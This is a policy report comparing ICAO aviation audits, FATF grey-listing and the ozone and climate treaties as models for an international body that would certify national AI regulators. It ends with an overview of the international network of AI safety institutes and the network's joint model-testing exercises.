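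A government can still opt out of a particular standard if it finds compliance impracticable, but it must notify ICAO of how its practice differs, and ICAO tells the other members. Opting out can lead other states to reject the country's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates, which they are obliged to recognise only if its rules meet ICAO's minimum.

This works only if governments know where they fall short. Just over 60 per cent of audited states have an effective system for identifying and reporting differences from the standards, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. A third of member states lack good procedures for updating their aviation laws when the standards change. Some countries probably depart from the standards without reporting it, or even without noticing.

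### How ICAO scores a government

ICAO launched its audit programme in 1999. Auditors work through a standard list of questions (790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024) and mark each one satisfactory, unsatisfactory or not applicable. Questions on aircraft design, for example, don't apply to a country that builds no aircraft. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions marked satisfactory.

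Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of a government's oversight. The scores below are averages for 159 states, in per cent.

| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to companies and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that conform to ICAO's standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
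| 3. State system | An aviation authority with enough money and staff | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified personnel | Inspectors with suitable training | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Technical guidance | Manuals, tools and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing | Checks on people and companies before they may operate | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
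| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Timely action on known problems, including penalties | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The first five elements cover what a regulator has in place, such as legislation, and the last three cover its activities, such as resolving safety issues. Over the decade, scores rose by an average of 9.6 points on the first five and only 3.7 on the last three. The gap is widest in West and Central Africa, where states average 83 per cent for legislation and 36 per cent for resolving safety issues, evidently because passing laws is easier than enforcing them against airlines.

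The overall average was 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024, up from 62.47 per cent ten years earlier. By April 2026 it had reached 70.4 per cent, as Omobola reported in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard. Nigeria's score had just risen from 70.23 to 91.45 per cent. Much of the work was at its airports, where auditors had marked 53 questions unsatisfactory in 2023, according to African Pilot (2026). But the new score came from a validation mission, which checks whether a government has fixed problems found earlier, so a fresh audit may find new ones. Among states that had more than one audit between 2014 and 2024, scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of about 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of about 15. ICAO takes the net gain as a sign that its audits work, but the many declines suggest that states need continued effort to maintain good oversight.

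Audits are also infrequent. ICAO carried out 36 between 2022 and 2024, not counting narrower checks and missions. At that rate it would need 16 years to audit every member once, although it chooses which states to visit partly by risk. Governments can also delay audits, and ICAO (2025) complained to its members that late requests to postpone often left no time to prepare an audit of another country instead. In its separate aviation security programme, governments asked to postpone about 30 per cent of audits.

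It is hard to establish whether the audits prevent accidents. ICAO applied the lowest fatal accident rate between 1975 and 1999 to later air traffic, and far fewer fatal accidents occurred than this projected. The gap measures the effect of the audits only if flying would have become no safer after 1999 without them, but accident rates had already been falling for decades. ICAO itself attributes part of the improvement to better technology and other safety measures. A stronger test would compare countries whose audit scores rose with similar countries whose scores did not. It would have to allow for wealth, because richer countries tend to have both better regulators and newer aircraft.

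### Consequences from other states

ICAO reserves its most serious finding, a "significant safety concern", for governments that cannot properly oversee their airlines, airports, aircraft or air traffic services. At the end of 2024, nine of these concerns were unresolved in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. ICAO can publicise such a concern and offer help, but only governments can keep a foreign airline out of their airspace.

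The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has its own programme for assessing whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's rating, which meant that Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. US airlines could no longer sell seats on their Mexican partners' flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico amended its aviation law in 2023, and the FAA restored the country's rating that September.

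The FAA had judged Mexico's regulator, but Mexico's airlines suffered much of the harm. This gave the airlines a reason to want a stronger regulator, whereas companies usually lobby for a weaker one. The pressure worked because Mexican airlines cannot easily replace the US market. A downgrade by a small country would have mattered much less.

### How FATF evaluates a country

FATF has about 40 members, but its standards reach a network of more than 200 jurisdictions and observers, according to FATF (2026). Regional bodies evaluate most non-members by the same method. Under the 40 Recommendations, which are not a treaty, governments should, for example, make money laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers and ensure that the authorities can find out who really owns a company.

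In a **mutual evaluation**, officials from other countries assess a government's laws and how well they work. They read the laws and rate technical compliance with each Recommendation from "compliant" to "non-compliant". They also visit the country and rate effectiveness on 11 outcomes from "high" to "low". The outcomes include whether the authorities prosecute money launderers and whether they confiscate criminals' money, so a country with an excellent confiscation law can still get a poor rating for confiscation in practice.

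FATF introduced effectiveness ratings in 2013 because too many countries had good laws that they barely used. Its new round of evaluations puts even more weight on results. According to FATF (2025), Belgium and Malaysia were the first members evaluated in this round. ICAO's questions also cover enforcement, but FATF rates effectiveness separately from laws, which makes it harder for a country to offset weak enforcement with good laws.

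A country with poor results usually has about a year to improve. If it does not, FATF may agree an action plan with its government and add it to the list of countries "under increased monitoring", commonly called the **grey list**. FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026 (FATF, 2026). To leave the list, a country must complete its plan, and assessors must confirm the reforms on site. Monaco was added in June 2024 (*Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, NEWS.MC, 2026) and left on 30 October 2026 with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On the same day, FATF warned Vietnam about slow reforms (*FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026).

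A separate blacklist contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to apply extra checks to business with Myanmar. It makes no such request about grey-listed countries, but being listed still affects them. The US Treasury tells American banks to consider FATF's position when they review their own policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* describes the European Union's own list of high-risk countries. A bank may turn away customers in listed countries to avoid the paperwork and the risk of trouble with its regulator.

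### What grey-listing costs, and who pays

The best-known estimate of the cost of grey-listing comes from Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

FATF does not list countries at random, which makes the effect of listing hard to isolate. A badly run country may be more likely both to be listed and to frighten investors for other reasons. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method that searches a large set of economic and political variables for those that predict listing or capital flows, then controls for them. This is better than picking a few controls by hand, but it cannot account for factors nobody measured, such as a corruption scandal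 that alarmed FATF and investors at the same time, so the exact figure is uncertain. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) found a smaller effect on a different measure. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments, while the number they sent did not change. Both studies suggest that a list can reduce financial flows into a country even with no formal sanctions attached.

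Critics say that this pressure produces compliance on paper. The strongest evidence is an experiment by Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), described in *Global Shell Games*. Posing as consultants, they emailed thousands of firms in more than 180 countries and asked to set up companies whose real owners would be hard to trace. FATF's standards require these firms to identify their customers. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for none at all.

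Firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain broke the rule more often than firms in tax havens or developing countries. Yet the grey list has consisted mostly of poorer countries, which have the least money to spend on satisfying assessors. In 2016, evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency of company ownership, but FATF did not grey-list it. That decision followed the rules, because a listing depends on a country's overall results, but it shows how a powerful country can have a serious weakness without facing the usual consequences.

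FATF has partly accepted the criticism. In October 2024 it changed its criteria to focus on its own members, high-income countries and countries with large financial sectors. The least developed countries now get two years to improve instead of one, and FATF will generally review them for listing only if they pose a significant risk. Wealthy countries can also be listed, as Monaco and Kuwait recently were.

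### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) modeled partly on ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization, which audits governments on shipping. The IAIO would set minimum standards for regulating AI and certify countries that meet them, while national regulators would oversee the companies. Trade measures would back the standards, as they do the ozone treaty. Certified countries would stop importing AI products, and goods made with AI, from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips.

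Suppose that an imaginary country, Ruritania, has one ambitious AI developer and a few large data centres, and wants a certificate. It begins by passing a law based on the IAIO's standard. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, the law requires three kinds of licence:

- **For models** that use more than a certain amount of training compute. The developer tells the regulator in advance what data and hardware it will use, and it or an outside tester evaluates the risks.
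- **For companies** that train such models. They must show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules in the past.
- **For data centres** above a certain size, such as 1,000 advanced chips. They must account for their chips, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

Trager and colleagues gave 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as an example of the first threshold. A figure 100 times higher, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, became common a year later.

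IAIO auditors then visit Ruritania's regulator. They check the law, the staff and the regulator's ability to enforce its decisions, and they probably rate it on a set of outcomes, as FATF does. If Ruritania has too few experts, it can ask the IAIO to monitor its developer directly, but only Ruritania can impose penalties.

The IAIO would need a minimum score for enforcement as well as for the total. Suppose the audit has 60 equally weighted questions, 40 about laws and resources and 20 about enforcement. Ruritania satisfies the auditors on 38 of the first group and 12 of the second, so it scores 83 per cent and gets its certificate. Two years later the developer trains a large model without a licence, and the government does nothing because it fears that the company will leave. At the next audit Ruritania still satisfies the auditors on 38 questions about laws and resources, but on only 2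 about enforcement. Its score is 67 per cent, close to the world average in aviation, although its regulator has almost stopped enforcing the law.

Ruritania does not meet that minimum, so it loses its certificate. Its developer can no longer sell to certified countries, and its data centres cannot buy new chips from them. To regain access, the government must penalise the developer, rebuild the regulator and pass another audit.

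In the basic version of the plan, each certified country chooses whether to impose these restrictions, and some might leave that to others. In the stronger version, no country can get a certificate until it has written the restrictions into law. Punishment is then automatic, and a government that wants to keep trading with Ruritania has to change its law and risk losing its certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one key market left, many others could follow.

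Research has found that treaties are most likely to achieve their aims when enforcement is tied to trade or finance. In 2022, 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's Recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. This rise is good evidence that countries will change their laws to keep access to markets, but weaker evidence that crime has fallen, because trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

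### Would the major AI powers accept it?

The plan has some attractions for the United States and China. Foreign inspectors would not enter their laboratories, and the IAIO could reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Like FATF, the IAIO would not need a treaty, which is an advantage if Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) is right that formal treaties were easier to agree when ICAO was founded than they are now.

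But the great powers broadly agree about aviation safety, and Trager and colleagues concede that these countries' interests in AI diverge. Writing the standards could also expose secrets. If a company found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, the IAIO ought to lower its threshold, but explaining why could alert the company's rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a new standard without giving the technical reasons. Other governments would then have to trust a competitor, which they might suspect of trying to burden their companies.

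Punishment is a bigger problem. The FAA can downgrade Mexico because Mexico needs the American market. If the United States lost its AI certificate, other countries would have to give up many of the best models, and few would. China has less to gain from a certificate than Ruritania. Under the proposal, certification is necessary for importing advanced chips but not sufficient, and the United States restricts chip sales to China for military reasons that would remain even if China had a good regulator.

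Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, argue that a few countries could start the organisation and use their trade policies to draw in the rest. This would probably work on countries that depend on the founders' markets, but less well on those with an alternative. If China led a rival group with its own certificates, governments might join the group whose market they needed more, and each group would have a reason to lower its standards to attract members.

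The proposal covers only civilian systems, which leaves military AI as a further gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also leaves defence out of its survey, because the rules are often unpublished and outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. Auditors would have the same problem, and a government could move a risky project into its defence ministry without losing its certificate.

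### Can trade measures reach AI services and open models?

An airline has to land its planes in the countries it serves, which gives those countries an easy point of control. Governments have weaker points of control over AI services. A company that sells access to a model needs payments, customers and usually a local office. A government can order the company to stop selling, and regulators can fine businesses that buy from it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades governments on their AI rules, and its criteria include rulings against foreign providers and market-access rules for cross-border services.

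Export restrictions would be easier to enforce. Chips are physical goods from a small number of suppliers, and a company in a certified country can refuse customers in Ruritania. Ho and colleagues anticipated that countries with inadequate AI governance might lose access to powerful systems in this way. The effect would grow over several years because existing chips would keep working.

Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, are much harder to restrict. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still download its R1 model, and American cloud companies were already offering it on their own servers. If Ruritania's developer gave its model away, an import ban would cost it little revenue, and the model could still spread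 in certified countries that had banned it. Governments could forbid their own cloud companies to host the model, which would stop most commercial use, but criminals could still run private copies.

The proposed ban on goods made with uncertified AI would be harder still to enforce. If an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part, nothing about the part would reveal it, so customs officers would have to rely on the manufacturer's paperwork. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products and that export controls would have to evolve. They are more confident about the law, arguing that world trade rules already allow restrictions for safety and national security, provided they do not arbitrarily favour domestic products.

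Trade measures would therefore give commercial developers a strong reason to want a good national regulator, but they would do little about models that are already public. Requiring a licence before training matters far more for those models than imposing a penalty afterwards.

### Is it enough to audit the regulator?

ICAO's scores measure a government's oversight of aviation, but travellers can reasonably infer something about the country's airlines from them, because a competent aviation regulator has methods that work. Regulators know how to test an engine, and investigators can usually work out why a plane crashed, so that governments can change the rules.

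An AI regulator may not have tests that reliably detect dangerous models. A state could have excellent laws, well-trained staff and a record of penalising companies, and still license a dangerous model because the available tests missed the danger. It would pass the audit, but its certificate would show only that it applies the standard. If audits took place every few years, a certificate could also cover several generations of models that the auditors had never considered.

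FATF's approach offers a partial remedy. The IAIO could assess a regulator's results as well as its powers. It could ask whether the regulator has ever delayed or refused a model, whether it can reproduce a developer's test results, and how quickly it acts on a reported danger. It could also have outside experts retest a sample of the models the regulator had approved. If the experts often found dangerous capabilities that the regulator had missed, the country would fail the audit even if its laws were good.

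Others would check the companies or their models too. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes two certificates that regulators in different countries could recognise, one for how a company manages its AI and one for the product itself. The data-centre audits that Belfield imagines could include evaluations. Both would give more direct evidence about safety, but Belfield's audits would bring back the foreign inspectors whom Trager and colleagues wanted to avoid. Retesting models already on sale is a reasonable compromise, because the testers would need little more access than a paying customer has. It would miss models that a company uses only internally, and the IAIO would have to trust the national regulator to check those.

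## Ozone and climate: agreed limits compared with national pledges

Scientists can test the effects of environmental treaties by measuring what is in the air. This is more direct than auditing a regulator, which gives only indirect evidence of whether planes or AI models are safe. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), governments jointly decide how much of each chemical a country may use. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own target for greenhouse gases, and international bodies collect reports and add up the results. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was an earlier attempt to set binding limits on greenhouse gases.

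| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the requirement?** | The parties jointly, with advice from expert panels | The parties, in a negotiation over each industrialised country's target | Each country for itself |
| **How exact is it?** | A yearly limit for each group of chemicals, with dates for cutting it | A limit on total emissions over several years | A shared temperature goal, and pledges in many different forms |
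| **Who checks, and with what access?** | A secretariat compares national data with the limits, and scientists measure the atmosphere | Expert teams review national emissions data | Expert teams review national reports |
| **What follows a failure?** | A recovery plan, often with aid, and possible loss of trading rights | A bigger cut in the next period | Talks with a committee that cannot punish |

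### Limits that tighten by vote

The Montreal Protocol mainly covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and similar chemicals. These chemicals release chlorine and bromine high in the atmosphere, which destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys.

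In 1987 the parties agreed to halve CFC consumption from mid-1998. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

Governments did not have to ratify these changes. According to the treaty text published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the parties must first seek consensus on an adjustment. If that fails, a two-thirds vote binds all parties if it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. In UNEP's earlier version of the text, the two-thirds had to represent at least half of all consumption, which gave the biggest users a near-veto. A proposal needs six months' notice and normally takes effect six months after the parties are notified of the decision, so a tighter limit can become binding in little more than a year. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records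 that the 1992 adjustments bound all parties in this way. Unlike in aviation, a government cannot opt out of an adjustment without leaving the treaty.

The parties have always reached consensus on adjustments, so nobody knows how a large country would react to losing a vote. The possibility of a vote probably still helps, because a government that expects to lose has a reason to settle.

Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which is slower and binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone but strongly warm the planet.

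Three expert panels advise the parties on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. Hundreds of scientists contribute to the main scientific assessment (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). The technology panel studies which substitutes work and reviews requests for exemptions. Its members come from countries including Brazil, China, Egypt and the United States (TEAP, 2026). Governments make the decisions, but they do not have to rely on chemical companies to tell them whether a substitute is possible.

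Reported consumption of ozone-depleting substances has fallen by about 99 per cent. The chemicals last for decades in the air, so the atmosphere responds more slowly. By 2025, the amount of chlorine and bromine above Antarctica had fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the ozone hole.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of the treaty's success. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because of unusual winds around Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the American agency that helps to measure the hole, reports that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. Had the treaty set a maximum size for the hole, instead of limiting something the parties controlled, they would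 have complied in one year and failed in the next because of the weather.

The Montreal Protocol's limits exempt chemicals that factories use as feedstock (raw material for making other chemicals), on the assumption that little escapes. Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimate that typically 3.6 per cent of production leaks, compared with 0.5 per cent in the reference case. If this leakage continues, it could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, even if every country stays within its limits.

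### Aid, trade and missed deadlines

Developing countries had little reason to give up cheap chemicals to repair damage that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties therefore created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching. Developing and developed countries hold equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. In November 2026 the parties approved another $695 million for the fund, as EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports.

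The treaty also used trade restrictions to encourage countries to join. Parties had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-parties, then stop selling to them, and stop importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the limits. Every country eventually joined. It is hard to tell how much the trade rules contributed, because China and India joined soon after the fund was created and had money to gain as well as trade to lose.

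When a country misses a limit, a committee of ten parties investigates why and recommends a response to the full membership. Russia announced in 1995 that it could not meet the 1996 deadline. The parties agreed a schedule with it, restricted its exports of the chemicals and made international funding depend on its progress. Donors then paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000, almost five years late. A harsher penalty might have driven Russia out of the treaty and left its factories running.

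### The CFC-11 emissions

The system depends on governments' own data, which proved badly wrong for CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production for years, but *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since 2012.

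Scientists can infer new production of CFC-11 without entering a factory. Sunlight destroys roughly a fiftieth of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year. In round numbers, if the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes, about 100,000 tonnes should disappear in a year. If the measured total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, another 60,000 tonnes must have entered the air. Old refrigerators and foam release some of that, and changes in the wind can distort the readings, but Montzka and colleagues concluded that new production was the most likely explanation for the slower decline they observed.

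Finding the source took longer. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11. *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used data from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly two provinces. No station was well placed to locate the rest. China tightened its enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The parties never formally found China in breach.

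Independent measurement exposed a breach that was missing from official reports, and publicity was enough to get a powerful government to act. But China had itself banned CFC-11, and its government was cracking down on companies that had broken Chinese law. Publicity might have achieved much less against a government that was cheating deliberately. Detecting the problem also took about six years, and it could get harder. Ozone monitoring stations are closing, and the WMO has warned that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

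### Kyoto's binding targets

The Kyoto Protocol gave industrialised countries binding targets that would together cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no binding targets. A country that emitted more than its target allowed would have to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the next period and could not sell emissions permits in the meantime.

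A country could avoid the penalty by declining to take a target for the next period. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, let its emissions rise far above its target and announced its withdrawal in 2011. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but refused new targets for the period after 2012.

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that remained full participants complied, nine of them by buying permits or credits. But much of the total reduction in emissions came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry, which mostly happened before any country signed the treaty.

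Estimates of Kyoto's effect on emissions vary. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, found that it lowered domestic emissions in countries with targets by about 7 per cent but did not lower their carbon footprints, which include emissions from making imported goods. Some pollution had therefore probably moved abroad. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, compared several countries with targets to weighted combinations of countries without them, and found little sign of an effect. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the growth in emissions from countries that Kyoto didn't limit.

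### Paris and the distance to its goal

The Paris Agreement got nearly every country to take part by letting each set its own target. Governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Every five years, each must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, which should go further than the last. Countries are legally required to submit these pledges but not to achieve them.

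Countries also report on their progress every two years under common rules. Experts review the reports, and other governments can ask questions. Every five years a **global stocktake** compares the world's progress with the goal, without grading individual countries.

Many governments submit their pledges and progress reports late. Only 60 of 193 parties met the September 2025 deadline for new pledges, according to Anderson (2025), in *World on Track for 2.8°C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*. By November 2026 the number had reached 167, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the annual climate summit. By then, nearly two years after the first progress reports were due, countries had submitted 140 of them, and experts had finished reviewing 112.

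According to the draft, the agreement also lowered expected warming from more than 4°C, in some earlier projections, to about 2.6°C. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because solar and wind power spread faster than forecasters expected. The 2.6°C projection also depends on governments keeping their promises.

UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report compares those promises with the goal. According to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026), the 2026 edition projects 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies and 2.6°C if every country delivers its pledge and continues with similar efforts. Full compliance would therefore close only a quarter of the gap between 2.8°C and 2°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had projected 2.3 to 2.5°C under the pledges. The projection rose because the United States left the agreement and because scientists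 revised their estimates of past emissions.

National pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). But returning to 1.5°C by 2100 after exceeding it would require a 45 per cent cut. Staying below 2°C would require 24 per cent, according to the extracts in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Even if poorer countries receive the aid that some of their pledges depend on, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path, about a tenth of global emissions in 2025.

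A monitor that checked only whether countries kept their pledges could make matters worse. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) points out that countries on track to meet their pledges typically set targets much weaker than what their current trends would achieve. Such a monitor would rate these countries above an ambitious government that narrowly missed a difficult target.

Governments could agree on stricter rules for pledges, but the climate talks require consensus because the parties never adopted a voting rule. At their November 2026 summit in Antalya, governments failed to agree on the main political declaration. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for an advocacy group that often sides with developing countries, blames the European Union for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. Carbon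 Brief's *COP31* (2026) instead stresses that the text lacked clear references. Governments also failed to agree on what a national pledge should contain or how the talks should make decisions.

### Was it the design or the problem?

Agreed limits can fail, as national pledges can. The Kyoto Protocol set agreed limits on emissions, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew.

The ozone problem was much easier to solve than climate change. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest expected to sell the substitutes. Climate policy has to change how the world produces electricity, steel, food and transport. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compares official and academic estimates of each treaty's value to the United States. Cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would have gained the country roughly $1.3 trillion even if it had acted alone, while Kyoto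 would have had a net cost of about $300 billion. The climate figure relied on estimates of damage that now look low, but it reflects how many American politicians saw the choice. Strict ozone rules were in the United States' interest whatever other countries did, so it did not face either version of the two-state game.

The Kigali Amendment helps separate the two explanations, because it uses the ozone treaty's institutions to control gases that warm the planet. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining a climate treaty on terms like Kyoto's. In 2022 it approved Kigali by 69 to 27, with support from American manufacturers that had substitutes to sell. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) cites an estimate that Kigali could avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The ozone treaty's institutions can therefore work for part of the climate problem, but that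 part has few producers and available substitutes.

The design of the agreements still mattered. Without the Montreal Protocol's fund, developing countries might have kept using CFCs, and without its adjustments the required cut might have stayed at half. Kyoto had no penalty for staying out comparable to Montreal's trade restrictions. Adding one would have been difficult because almost every traded product takes energy to make. The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making some goods, and Chatterjee and Kung report that developing countries were still objecting to the charge in Antalya.

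### What this means for AI

The ozone treaty's record supports only some of the trade measures that Trager and colleagues propose for AI. In 1993 the ozone parties decided that it was not feasible to ban products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Banning goods made with uncertified AI would not be feasible either. Restrictions on chips and on access to models are closer to what the ozone parties did.

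*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes agreeing a general convention first and detailed protocols later, as governments did for ozone and climate. Reaching specific limits this way could be fast or very slow. The first ozone limits came two years after the general convention, but the climate convention dates from 1992 and Kyoto's targets did not become binding until 2005.

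Frontier AI, like ozone-depleting chemicals, has few producers. Whether it has substitutes depends on what a treaty would limit. If a treaty required models to refuse to help with biological weapons, companies could sell models with good safeguards, and most customers would hardly notice the difference. A cap on capability would be more like a cap on energy, because customers and armies want capability and have no substitute for it. An international body would therefore have a better chance of agreeing on required safeguards than on capability limits, even if only capability limits can control some risks.

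A Paris-style system would be easier to start, and AI companies' voluntary commitments already resemble it somewhat. But climate pledges have a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, which lets UNEP add them together and compare the total with the goal. No one can add a promise to test for cyberattack skills to a promise to protect model weights, so reviewers would have no total to compare with a goal. The UN's scientific panel on AI could help develop a common measure.

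The adjustment procedure is probably the most useful part of the ozone treaty to copy. An AI treaty could let its members revise a compute threshold or a required test by vote, requiring separate majorities among the countries that build frontier models and those that only use them. Adding a new kind of limit could still require ratification. The United States and China might refuse to join a body that could outvote them, but the separate majorities would give them some protection, as the original voting rule did for the largest users of CFCs.

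The comparison with AI is weakest on detection. Anyone can sample the air for CFC-11, but a secretly trained model need not leave any trace outside the data centre. The illegal CFC-11 went undetected for about six years, and because production then stopped, it probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, whereas a dangerous AI model could cause serious harm within weeks of its release. An AI treaty with limits as clear as Montreal's would still need a way to find breaches before release, which the ozone treaty never needed.

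## The network of AI safety institutes and joint safety research

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced AI to find dangerous models before their release. Some use "security" or "standards" instead of "safety" in their names. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which does not include China, launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

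The network is a forum with no treaty and no authority over its members. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, published the network's founding fact sheet (2024), which lists four areas of work: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and including more countries.

The network's shared guidance works differently from the tests that its best-known member, the UK institute, runs on companies' unreleased models.

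| | The network's guidance | The UK institute's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the requirement?** | The member institutes, building on an American draft | Nobody; the institute chooses what to test |
| **How exact is it?** | Detailed on how to measure, silent on how much risk is acceptable | No legal pass mark |
| **Who checks, and with what access?** | Nobody | The institute's staff, with whatever access a company grants |
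| **What follows a failure?** | Nothing | The company decides what to fix |

### A new name and a narrower aim

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflected the group's evolving priorities and the need for measurement to keep up with the technology.

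Another explanation for the network's name change is political. In *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, Hersey and Yoo (2025) described it as the latest of several such changes. Earlier that year, the UK's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A name without "safety" was presumably easier for the Trump administration to support. The two explanations are compatible, because most of the network's published work was already about measurement.

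### Three rounds of joint testing

The members have published three joint exercises, the last of which had two parts. They wanted to learn how to test models together, not to rank them.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | US, UK and Singapore |
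| Languages, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | About 700 prompts on five kinds of harm | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan |
| Agents: fraud and data leaks, 2025 | Two unnamed models, one with public weights | 9 | 156 tasks per language | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| Agents: hacking, 2025 | Two unnamed models with public weights | Not compared | 119 hacking puzzles | UK, EU and Australia |

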